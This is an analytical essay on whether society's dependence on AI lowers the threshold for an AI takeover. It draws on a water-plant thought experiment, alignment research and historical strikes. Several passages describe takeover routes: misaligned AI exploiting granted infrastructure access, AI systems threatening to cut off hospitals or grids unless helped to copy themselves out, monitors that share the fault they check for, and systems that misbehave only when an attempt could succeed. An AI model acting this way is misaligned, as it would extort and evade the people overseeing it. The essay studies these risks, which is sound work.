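# Does society's dependence on AI make an AI takeover easier? The skeptical arguments

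## What does it mean for dependence on AI to make takeover easier?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over society that people did not grant and cannot take back. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and what would make it easier. One argument is that the more a society relies on AI to run its economy and infrastructure, the less an AI system would have to do to seize control. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a strong version of this argument. MIRI expects superintelligent systems to end up running important parts of the economy without any hostile act on their part, and to be able to commandeer what they run.

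The *takeover threshold* is the least capability, access and coordination that AI systems would need for a takeover to succeed. The *lowered-threshold thesis* is that growing dependence on AI reduces this threshold. Skeptics either deny the thesis or think the reduction is too small to matter. Their case is easy to misread because people often confuse the thesis with two more modest claims about dependence.

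### What counts as a takeover

The definition requires that people did not grant the control and cannot take it back. A city that hires an AI company to time its traffic lights has granted the control, so that is not a takeover. Neither is a hijacking that technicians undo by the end of the week. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on a similar distinction, between cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be impossible. This distinction can blur in practice, because regaining control might be possible but require sacrifices that no government would ever make.

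Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes a clique of people using AI to seize power for themselves, and a world that AI has made too complex for anyone to steer. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, also argues that writers on takeover tend to neglect the step from AI systems gaining power to people losing it, which needs its own argument. AI systems could dominate people, by exercising illegitimate power over what they do; incapacitate them, by undermining their ability to get food and shelter and build a decent life; or disenfranchise them, by ending humanity's influence over where civilization goes. Takeover as defined here is closest to disenfranchisement. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the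 case for expecting such power is speculative.

Most takeover scenarios involve *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes a harmless-looking example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Takeover becomes a concern when a system with a wrong goal can also plan. Such a system might try to gather money, computing power and access to other machines simply because they help with almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". Dependence affects that move because AI systems have less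 power left to gain if people have already given them control.

### A town and its water plant

*Dependence* here means reliance on a service whose loss would do serious harm before people could find a substitute. An office that uses an AI system heavily to write its newsletter does not depend on it in this sense, because losing the system would only be an inconvenience.

Suppose software runs a town's water plant. It reads the sensors, sets the chlorine dose and schedules the pumps, and the engineers who once did this by hand have retired. If the software stops, or starts doing things nobody at the plant asked for, the town has to get its water some other way. It might call the old engineers back and rig the pumps for manual operation, or pay another supplier to install a different system. The *replacement time* is the time needed to restore enough of a lost service by other means, so if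 the quickest of these options takes nine days, the replacement time is nine days. For the town, "enough" includes drinking water, working toilets and pressure in the fire hydrants, but not automatic billing or green lawns.

Meanwhile the water tower holds two days' supply, and tanker trucks from nearby towns could stretch that to five. These five days are the town's *holding-out time*, the time a society can go without a service before it must give in or suffers irreversible harm. Much of the dispute about dependence is over which of these two times is longer. The town could have changed both in advance. A second tower would have lengthened the holding-out time, and two operators who practiced running the plant by hand every month might have cut the replacement time to hours. Manual operation, like a second supplier, is a *fallback*, meaning another way to provide a service when the usual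 system fails. Both times also depend on conditions outside the town. Tankers would not come, for example, if every plant in the region ran the same software and lost it on the same morning.

Now suppose the software is still running and the mayor wants it off. The town owns the plant, the contract lets the council cancel at will, and the mayor can sign the order immediately. The mayor has *formal authority*, which is the legal right to decide, whether or not the decision can be carried out. *Effective control* is the practical ability to get it carried out. The mayor has little of that, because a substitute is nine days away and the town has only five days of water. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction more generally. An organization may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly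 difficult because it lacks a workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, tested procedures and staff who keep their skills can make switching off less disruptive again.

Requiring human approval at the plant does not establish who has control either. An operator who approves each change to the chlorine dose needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in and a way to change the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that without these, approval becomes largely a formality.

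### Costly failure, reluctance to switch off, and seizure

People who call dependence on AI dangerous may mean different things. They may mean that *dependence makes failures more harmful*. For example, a bad update could shut down a town's water pumps and force its hospital to send patients elsewhere, without any AI system gaining anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, as the town does, even if AI gains none.

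The damage grows when many places rely on the same product, because a single cause can then make several supposedly separate systems fail together. This is called *common-cause failure*. In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next, as when a power outage stops the water pumps. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls a loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty or expense. A national water outage could be an example.

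Others mean that *dependence makes people reluctant to switch AI off*. The council learns that the software has been misreporting chlorine levels. Shutting it down today would be the cautious choice, but that would mean nine days without a working plant, so the council leaves it on while someone investigates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and national security, describes the same problem at the scale of a civilization. In its account, competition pushes everyone to adopt more AI, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, much as nobody can shut off a power grid without immense harm. But modern countries depend on their power grids without being governed by them, so being unable to do without a system doesn't by itself put that system in control. Reluctance does give a misaligned system time to keep operating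 after people have noticed that something is wrong. The system could do a lot in that time, but the council can use the same weeks to train operators and line up another supplier, which should make it less reluctant to shut the software down.

Another claim is that *dependence lets AI systems seize lasting control*, and only this one is the lowered-threshold thesis. For this to happen at the water plant, the software would have to use its position to get something it keeps after the town has found other water. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives an early sketch of how that might go. AI systems that form part of hospitals, electric grids or food supply could "go on strike", threatening to take infrastructure down unless their developers help them copy themselves out of the company's computers. If the town pays a ransom and has its manual pumps working on day ten, it has suffered extortion, but the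 harm ends there. The town is on a path that could end in takeover if its concession makes the next demand harder to refuse, for example by letting a copy of the system run where nobody can reach it or by giving up the passwords to the plants upstream.

The same event can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. An outage that costs billions supports the claim about costly failures. A ministry that keeps a flawed system running because it has no substitute supports the claim about reluctance. To support the claim about seizure, either example would also need a system that acts on the opportunity and an account of why its gains would last. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that dependence by itself is insufficient for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring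 it. A defender of the thesis can answer that costly failure and reluctance are what make seizure possible, since a threat to cut off the water works only on a town that cannot do without it. That seems right, so skeptics still have to explain which step from dependence to seizure fails.

### What goes into the threshold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would allow AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the systems AI interacts with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and which actions people have authorized it to take. Dependence mainly affects the deployment environment. A society that relies on AI for water, payments and hospital schedules has put it in critical places and usually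 given it access and permissions there. An AI that already has the pump passwords does not need the skill to steal them. Access can therefore substitute for capability, which is the main reason to expect the capability threshold for takeover to fall as dependence grows.

It is harder to say how dependence affects the coordination a takeover would require. An AI system that runs one town's water supply has leverage over that town, but controlling a country would require AI systems in many plants, banks and ministries to act together, or one system to reach into all of them. Bales, sketching why some people expect AI systems to gain power, describes systems throughout the economy and the military that might seize more of it, "at least if they could coordinate". Growing dependence could give AI more access but spread that access over more systems that would need to cooperate, lowering one part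 of the threshold while raising another. Nobody can quantify the overall threshold, and experts disagree even about the level of capability that a loss of control would require. Arguments about the threshold are mostly about whether more dependence would lower it if AI got no more capable.

The threshold does not include a system's propensity to attempt a takeover. Relying on a system does not by itself give it the aim of ruling, though it may make an attempt more attractive to a system that already has that aim. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic analyses of AI risk assume systems powerful enough to take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, deciding whether to try becomes a much more complicated trade-off for a system. A lower threshold would shift that trade-off toward trying.

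Stix and colleagues' term "state of vulnerability" is close to the idea of a lowered threshold. Society enters this state when advanced AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough resources, access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state unless it strategically manages the pressures toward wider use of AI. But the trigger can be either misalignment or a malfunction, so the term covers much besides takeover.

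### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is people's slow loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgment. It can happen without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept in contrast to abrupt takeover. After the water plant, the town council might hand AI the budget, then zoning, then the drafting of bylaws, each time because AI did the work better and more cheaply. Twenty years later, council members approve plans they cannot assess, even though the software has never disobeyed an order. Discussions of the subject, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), often contrast gradual accounts with sudden ones. Whether any AI system acts to gain control is a better test than speed, since a misaligned system could spend years on a takeover. Several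 of the skeptical arguments assume a system that does, so they have much less force against gradual disempowerment.

### The skeptical arguments

Skeptics about the lowered-threshold thesis rely on four arguments.

- AI comes from many *providers* (companies or public bodies that train AI models or supply them as a service), so a takeover would require rival systems to cooperate or one of them to overpower the rest.
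- People keep legal authority over AI systems and own the machines that run them, so they can cancel contracts, cut off funds and send someone to pull the plug.
- AI needs people to maintain and supply the machines it runs on, so a system that brought the human economy to a halt would soon stop as well.
- Dependent societies have recovered from severe failures, which suggests that they can find substitutes before they have to give in.

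The argument from many providers is weaker if their models belong to one *model lineage*, meaning models that share an ancestor, such as a base model or a "teacher" model whose outputs they were trained on. Related models may share a flaw even when competing companies sell them. The argument from human workers would no longer hold if there were *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without people.

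Someone could accept the lowered-threshold thesis and still think takeover unlikely because they believe developers will learn to prevent misalignment. A skeptic about the thesis may also think takeover quite likely, for example because a capable enough system might break into whatever it needed, whether or not anyone relied on it.

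## Why might dependence make takeover easier?

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a world that depends heavily on AI but where nothing has gone wrong yet. AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centers. They write most of the code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most trades and run most investment firms, and they would do the fighting if there were a war. People still work in these fields, but they need AI to explain what is happening and suggest what to do. Christiano thinks that if all these systems somehow came to want to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

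Christiano did not consider the claim that AI systems could eventually take over to be the controversial part of his talk. He thinks that AI systems acting together could eventually do so even in the futures he is optimistic about. Those futures go well because people delay reaching that point until they have good reason to believe the systems won't try, either because misalignment turned out to be a false alarm or because researchers dealt with it. So for Christiano the main question is whether the systems would try. He called his conclusions speculative, with a likelihood in the "tens of percent".

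An audience member asked whether this was already the case, given how many people would die if the power grid went out. The discussion turned to PID controllers, the simple feedback loops that hold temperatures and pressures steady in factories and power stations. Christiano accepted that the result could be catastrophic if some very common machine failed everywhere at once, but said this wasn't a striking claim. He also guessed that humanity would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned against people on the same day.

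Dependence alone doesn't make takeover possible. The world depends heavily on PID controllers, but they can't seize control of anything because they can only adjust things like valves and heaters. The AI systems in Christiano's scenario are more widespread and far more capable than those of 2023, so the scenario alone doesn't show how much of the danger comes from dependence. For the lowered-threshold thesis to hold, dependence has to help a system that is no more capable than before, which it might do in several ways.

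### Access that AI systems already have

An AI system that already balances load for a power grid operator does not have to break in, avoid detection or learn how the grid works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar example from cloud computing. A system with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources, which it would need to run copies of itself.

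Authorized access also makes misuse harder to spot. Security software exists to catch intrusions, such as an outsider opening a valve at the water plant. But if the plant's own controller opens the valve, it looks like normal operation until somebody investigates.

But this kind of access has limits. The software that doses a town's chlorine cannot move money or command police, and a thousand such systems with narrow permissions may be less useful to an AI attempting a takeover than one general-purpose agent with broad permissions. How far this access lowers the threshold for takeover therefore depends on how broad people let the permissions become.

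Several writers expect AI systems to gain very broad access. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expectations about advanced AI, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI to be part of many critical systems, including military ones, within a few years. He argues that competition will drive this, because a country that held back would be at the mercy of its adversaries. He compares promises to keep a human in the loop with the old assurance that nobody would connect AI to the internet. The survey also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who predicts that "especially savvy" AI agents will work their way into power grids, financial systems and users' personal lives, which will make them harder to deactivate. Hendrycks's prediction needs a stronger assumption than Aschenbrenner's, because it requires the agents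 to seek out this access themselves. Aschenbrenner expects people to grant it in order to compete, and any system that later turned out to be misaligned could then use it.

### What it costs to switch AI off

Sienicki and Sienicki examine the common reply that people can always turn a computer off. This works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They think these conditions often hold, and that disconnecting a model is a practical and effective safeguard when it runs on known machines.

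Dependence mainly undermines the last condition. At the water plant, for example, the town would run out of water before it had a substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people could still reverse the delegation in practice.

Dependence matters for the takeover threshold because avoiding shutdown is otherwise hard. If people could switch off a misaligned system without disruption, it would have to hide what it was doing, copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to leave it running, and each of these takes skill. The software at the water plant can stay on for a while without doing any of them.

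Backup systems can make the problem better or worse. Being able to run a town's water plant by hand makes it easier to switch off the software. A second copy of the same software will keep the water flowing if a server breaks, but if the software itself is the danger, the town has to shut down both copies. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that redundancy helps only when the backup is independent of the failure.

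Building independent backups takes money and effort, and people have to start before they need them. In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a mass failure of automated systems unless they had made a large, deliberate effort to depend on them less, which he thought might be very expensive. A council that can't afford a second water tower in a good year is unlikely to pay retired engineers to practice for an emergency that has never happened.

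### Skills that nobody practices

People who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to do it, and eventually nobody is left who ever had that ability. This lengthens the replacement time. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline can start early, because people invest less in skills they expect machines to take over. A teenager who thinks software will run every water plant in ten years has little reason to learn the trade, even if the software isn't good enough yet.

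Scarce skills make simultaneous failures much worse. Suppose ten engineers in a region still know how to run a plant by hand, and each needs nine days to bring one back into service. If one town loses its software, it waits nine days. If forty towns lose theirs on the same morning, the last ten wait thirty-six days. Each town's fallback relies on engineers whom the other towns may need at the same time, so the wait can grow even if no town becomes more dependent on its own software.

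People also need skill to notice when something is wrong. Christiano pointed out that most people already don't know how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that it does, which he doesn't think is bad in itself. But somebody at Amazon does know. In his scenario, AI makes most of the decisions, and it may be that only AI knows the details. People may not even have studied the AI systems closely before deploying them, since AI would increasingly do that too. An audience member objected to this last step, and Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI if there were fewer systems and more human work went into each deployment.

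### AI that checks other AI

When people can't follow how an AI system makes its decisions, they have to judge it by its results, and they need help doing so. Christiano expects AI to do most of the work of detecting and correcting bad behavior by other AI, and he expects this to extend to ordinary law enforcement. He does not think this is necessarily dangerous, because hopeful accounts of the future also have good AI keeping bad AI in check. But a takeover would no longer have to get past many human inspectors, and if the AI inspectors shared the fault they were supposed to find, there might be few other safeguards to stop it.

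*What failure looks like* explains why such faults might be hard to remove. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system. These attempts work only with some advantage in knowledge over the systems being suppressed. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people have to automate the immune system too, and whatever produced influence-seeking in the original systems could also produce it there. An influence-seeking system that can detect what its inspectors are looking for will also do well on their tests.

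Correcting bad behavior might teach an AI system the wrong lesson. If a system disables a server and its developers penalize it in training, it might learn to leave servers alone, or it might learn to make sure that nobody can penalize it afterward. Christiano said in the talk that he didn't know which lesson training would teach. He feared that systems would learn to avoid small misdeeds, which people catch and punish, and to misbehave only when the attempt was big enough to succeed. People who were good at fixing small failures might then never see a medium-sized one that could have warned them.

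Dependence could affect whether AI systems try to take over, as well as whether they can. As long as takeover is impossible, a misaligned system has good reason to behave, because an attempt would fail and people would correct the system. Christiano compares a takeover by many systems to a human revolt or coup. Joining is a losing move as long as every system expects the others to stay in line, but it may be a winning one if each expects the others to join. A war or some other shock could cause the systems to switch from staying in line to joining, and the easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start one. All of this assumes that many of the systems are misaligned at the same time and would act together, and how likely that is depends a lot on how similar they are.

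In his 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that society would eventually become so dependent on automated systems that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning a breakdown of many such systems at once. After this tipping point, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from whatever followed the breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. If that is right, years of good behavior before the tipping point are weak evidence about what happens after it, because the same systems could act differently once their circumstances changed.

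In the discussion under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers had missed how violent this scenario was. He thought AI systems in conflict with humanity would end up controlling the military, and that readers should picture robot armies. Christiano agreed that military control was a central example but expected things to fail before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". In one example from his essay, military leaders issue an order that is not carried out, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem. This is close to the lowered-threshold thesis, because an AI system that could never win a war against people might not need to if the armed forces already ran on AI.

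### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because institutions can't function without them. Armies need soldiers and tax offices need clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over human work and thinking, and losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, if automated companies earn most of the money, politicians may listen more to the companies than to voters, and pass laws that help the companies automate further.

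The second kind of influence may matter more for takeover. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many people to go along with it. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated security forces, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, would remove the risk of soldiers refusing orders, both for an AI and for a human dictator. Some critics of the paper think a few people are more likely than AI to end up with most of the power.

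The paper leaves open how much this would help an AI system that set out to take over, and one of its authors, replying to a critic online, granted that it doesn't explain the link to takeover risk in detail. The same author still thinks gradual disempowerment raises the risk of takeover in much the way that a race between AI developers does, only more generally. A race leaves developers less time to discover that an AI system has a bad goal and makes them reluctant to stop when they do, though it doesn't give any system such a goal. Weak institutions might likewise leave fewer people able to resist a takeover without making any AI system more inclined to attempt one. The analogy is plausible, but nobody has yet worked it out in enough detail to say how large the effect would be.

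### Disempowerment spirals

One possible reason people might not stop all this, even if it happened over years and in plain sight, is a *disempowerment spiral*, in which a threat damages people's ability to respond to it, allowing it to grow and do more damage. Organized crime can take over a city this way without ever being stronger than the whole city at once. A gang frightens a few witnesses and bribes a few police officers, so prosecutors win fewer cases. More people then decide it is safer to keep quiet, and the gang can afford more bribes.

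To respond to a threat, people must understand what is happening, be able to act, and work together. Dependence on AI could weaken each of these abilities. People who get their information and analysis from AI may have trouble recognizing a problem with AI. They may recognize it but lack the engineers to run systems by hand. Or each town might have a few competent engineers but no way to send them where they are needed, because AI also handles communications and transport. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about crises in general, describe how a society can keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilize them. They also describe how a failure can prolong itself, as when a breakdown in communications hinders the crews who would repair it.

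The point of no return in a spiral usually comes well before the collapse. A city can lose the ability to deal with the gang on its own while it still has a mayor, a police force and a functioning court. People may not notice, because an institution doesn't find out it has lost a power until it tries to use it. The researcher David Dalrymple, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes, expects a similar gap with AI. He thinks human extinction is probably ten to twenty years away, but that an irrecoverable loss of control, caused by economic competition or by AI's psychological hold on people, could be only one to five years away.

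The spiral explains how a society might fail to respond, but it doesn't show that one would. Many threats provoke a response that reduces them. A city may elect a new prosecutor after its first witness is murdered, for example. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that feedback can calm a crisis as well as worsen it, and think researchers have to establish which it does in each system.

### Societies that push back

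In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and others who foresee a slow decline, describe only the feedback that makes things worse. He says they treat the public as onlookers, assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, and say little about how people would interpret what was happening to them, organize against it and perhaps fight over it. Yet rapid technological change has repeatedly led to organized resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these revolts often had little lasting effect, but he thinks today's workers may do better because many of those whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled professionals who are better placed to organize. Hollywood writers, for example, went on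 strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

Of the mechanisms above, this criticism most weakens the disempowerment spiral and the decline of human-run institutions, since both require people to keep losing influence without responding effectively. It also weakens the argument from lost skills. If Europe, China and the United States adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, as Jedlička expects, some places will probably keep people who can run a power station by hand, and they might be able to help the others. Unions and voters could also limit the access that AI systems are given.

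Jedlička's criticism is much weaker against the argument about how hard it would be to switch AI off. He believes that societies do get locked in to technologies, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with how good the technology is. His example is railways, where a few political decisions fixed the distance between the rails for a very long time. He also predicts that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful political bloc to defend it, and he calls these people "AI-loyalists". The mayor who wanted to shut down the water plant's software might then face a lawsuit from the supplier and a protest by its employees, as well as a water shortage. Jedlička's criticism also leaves the problem of AI checking other AI largely untouched, because a strike or a riot does not make the systems easier to inspect.

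Jedlička says his argument does not rule out attempts at takeover, which could happen whatever the public was debating. The unrest he predicts could help such an attempt succeed. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come when society was already in trouble, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A country divided between AI-loyalists and their opponents, with strikes at its data centers and soldiers on the streets, might be in that kind of trouble.

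## When does supplying an essential service give political power?

Power companies, banks and cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not govern the people who depend on them. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis take this as evidence that people can depend heavily on a supplier without falling under its control.

Suppliers of essential services do benefit from being indispensable. In October 2008 the US Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system because letting large banks collapse looked worse, and the banks didn't have to threaten anyone to get it. But the rescue didn't give them control of the government, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to regulate them much more tightly, over their objections.

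### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. He held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which he wrote as Pab = Dba. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls as it gets easier for B to obtain it elsewhere. In one of his examples, the only lender in town can more or less dictate terms to a home builder who needs a loan, but loses power if a second lender opens, even though the builder wants the house as much as ever.

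Emerson defined one party's power over another as the amount of the other's resistance it could overcome. This implies that a supplier's threat to cut off service works only when giving in seems less bad than going without. An electric company easily gets people to pay their bills because they hardly resist. If it demanded that the city cancel its elections, it would meet far more resistance, and many people might prefer a blackout.

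The dependence usually runs both ways. The company needs its customers' money, workers who will turn up, and permission to run cables under the streets. Emerson therefore wrote a second equation for B's power over A, and defined A's power advantage as its power over B minus B's power over A. If the two powers are equal, neither side dominates, but each can still exert a lot of control over the other. Governments and large banks are roughly in this position, since either could ruin the other.

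Emerson expected a relationship to be unstable when one side has the advantage, because the stronger party will be tempted to use its power and the weaker one will try to reduce its disadvantage. The weaker party might learn to want the service less, or find another source. It might also give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, for example by granting it money or prestige. Or the weaker parties might combine, as in Emerson's example of labor unions, so that the stronger one can no longer play them off against each other.

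Public regulation works much like a union. A household can't bargain with an electricity monopoly, but a regulator acting for every household can cap the monopoly's prices, require it to serve everyone and revoke its license. Many governments also have emergency powers to take over a utility, so its owners could lose the company by threatening to shut it down. Emerson's example of limited power is a university dean, who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor.

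In a more worrying part of the theory, weaker parties sometimes change what they value so that obeying hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction and pointed out that it leaves them just as vulnerable to the next demand. For example, a town might give the software at its water plant a little more authority each year and stop minding. The software could keep gaining authority without ever making a demand big enough for the town to risk an outage by refusing.

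Emerson did not say exactly how the two parts of dependence combine, and thought researchers would have to learn this by observation. So the rule can't give a number for how much power an AI provider or an AI system has. It is also easy to apply after the fact, when everyone knows who gave in. It is most useful for comparing cases where one part of the relationship changed and the rest stayed roughly the same.

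### Trade and networks

The economist Albert Hirschman had applied a similar idea to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbors through trade. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than two percent of Germany's trade. A halt in trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but barely affected Germany. Hirschman called this the influence effect, which Eichengreen (2026) describes as a dominant state arranging its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself.

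Hirschman's theory implies that a large economy doesn't automatically give a country much leverage. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tried to measure the power countries could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They measured potential power, so their results don't show how often such threats work. It is also hard to tell how much of Germany's influence over Bulgaria came from trade and how much came from the German army.

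Hirschman later became less pessimistic about small countries. In a 1978 essay, *Beyond asymmetry*, he criticized himself for having neglected how they might escape dependence. A small country thinks constantly about its powerful partner, which has many other concerns, so the small country may work harder to get free than the large one does to keep it dependent. Europe, though far from small, made a similar effort when it lost most of its Russian gas. It is less clear that this helps with AI, because a system that runs a water plant can attend to the town constantly, while the town council has many other things to deal with.

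Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at whole networks, such as those that carry payments or internet traffic. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because new members want to connect where most others already are. Leaving a hub is then hard even if a better service exists, because a rival has to persuade many users to move together. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect.

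One such hub is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In March 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. This badly hurt Iran, but SWIFT didn't gain any political power from it. It was following European law, and the power belonged to the governments that could give it orders. This supports the skeptics' view that a supplier can be essential to the whole world and still be under someone else's control.

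Farrell and Newman also found that a central position is not enough. The United States had the jurisdiction and domestic institutions to obtain information from internet companies, but it lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other countries off. In finance it could do both, as long as its allies agreed. They exclude markets where many suppliers sell the same commodity, since buyers there can go elsewhere. A misaligned AI system with effective control of a hub might be able to cut someone off without the legal authority that the United States lacked.

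### Northern Ireland in 1974 and 1977

In January 1974 a new executive took office in Northern Ireland, with power shared between unionists, who wanted the region to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. In the Sunningdale Agreement the month before, the parties had also planned a Council of Ireland that would involve the Irish government. Many unionists hated this. According to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*, they tried rallies, a petition and disrupting the assembly, with little effect.

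On May 14 the assembly voted 44 to 28 to reject a motion condemning the new arrangements. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of unionist members of trade unions working with paramilitaries and politicians, announced a general strike. It had recruited workers in the power stations, and power cuts began the next morning. Several large factories had closed by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. Paramilitaries blocked roads to keep people from going to work.

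The strikers kept some electricity flowing. The power workers supplied about half of what the region needed, according to NZPA's *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a news agency report from that week. On May 21 the executive's minister of commerce, Hume (1974), said only two power stations were running. One of them relied on a single generating set that had been giving trouble, and either half of the grid could collapse at any moment.

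The executive had formal authority over electricity and petrol, but the strikers had much of the effective control. The British government told Parliament on May 20 that the executive was responsible for rationing power and that Army technicians were available if needed (Hansard, 1974). However, the strikers decided how much power there was to ration, and they cut petrol supplies to punish the executive for sending electricity to industry.

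The British government had promised Parliament that it would not be "intimidated or blackmailed" into negotiating, according to Hansard. On May 27 the army took over 21 filling stations. But Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, later implied that this was a political gesture, because the strikers could supply more fuel and electricity than the government. On May 28 people in the region expected power generation to stop, and the sewage system was getting worse. Brian Faulkner, who headed the executive, asked Rees to open talks with the strikers. Rees refused, Faulkner and the other unionist ministers resigned, and the executive fell.

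This is about the best historical example of the lowered-threshold thesis. The same people had failed with ordinary political methods and won within two weeks once they controlled the power stations. But the executive was already weak. In the February 1974 election to the British Parliament, unionists opposed to Sunningdale had won eleven of Northern Ireland's twelve seats and 51 percent of the vote, against 13 percent for unionists who supported it. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, thinks the strike succeeded mainly because its leaders could draw on a deep sense of alienation among Protestants. The chaotic British response and support in the power, gas and petrol industries were also key reasons.

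The strikers also did not get to govern. By withholding electricity they could bring down a government, but that gave them no way to install another. Support for the strike began to fall as soon as Faulkner resigned. The strikers did not get the new assembly elections they had demanded, and Northern Ireland went back to direct rule from London.

Three years later, some of the same people tried again. In May 1977 Ian Paisley, a unionist politician, led a strike to bring back a regional government with majority rule and to get tougher action against the Irish Republican Army. Northern Ireland still had the same sort of power system, and the power station at Ballylumford supplied about two-thirds of the region's electricity. The station's workers refused to shut it down, according to CAIN, an archive of the conflict at Ulster University. Police recorded about a thousand complaints of intimidation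 in the first three days, and many workers resented the threats.

The government was also better prepared. NZPA's *Last-minute bid to halt strike* reported that Britain was sending 1,200 more soldiers and had military experts ready to run power stations. Phoenix's *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* cites an official assessment, found in state papers, that the strike failed mainly because it had no single clear objective to unite unionists. The government never had to test its plan for the power stations. Even so, according to CAIN, Rees's successor, Roy Mason, wrote in his memoirs that the outcome had been close.

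The public needed electricity about as badly in 1977 as in 1974, but in 1977 the workers would not withhold it, and the government might have been able to replace them if they had. Emerson's rule covers the possibility of replacement through the availability of alternatives. It is less useful for explaining the workers' refusal to strike, because it treats a supplier as a single actor, and the 1977 strike failed partly because the workers did not do what its leaders wanted.

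### The controllers who lost

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. Their union, PATCO, believed the country could not fly without them. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired the more than 11,000 who didn't. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who hadn't joined the strike took over. Airlines had to cut flights, but most of the schedule was soon running again.

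It took years to train enough new controllers, so PATCO was right that its members were hard to replace. But the government only needed enough flights to get by before the public lost patience, and it had those within days because the Federal Aviation Administration had planned for a strike well in advance. People could also drive, take a train or put off a trip, whereas they have no such alternatives to sewage service.

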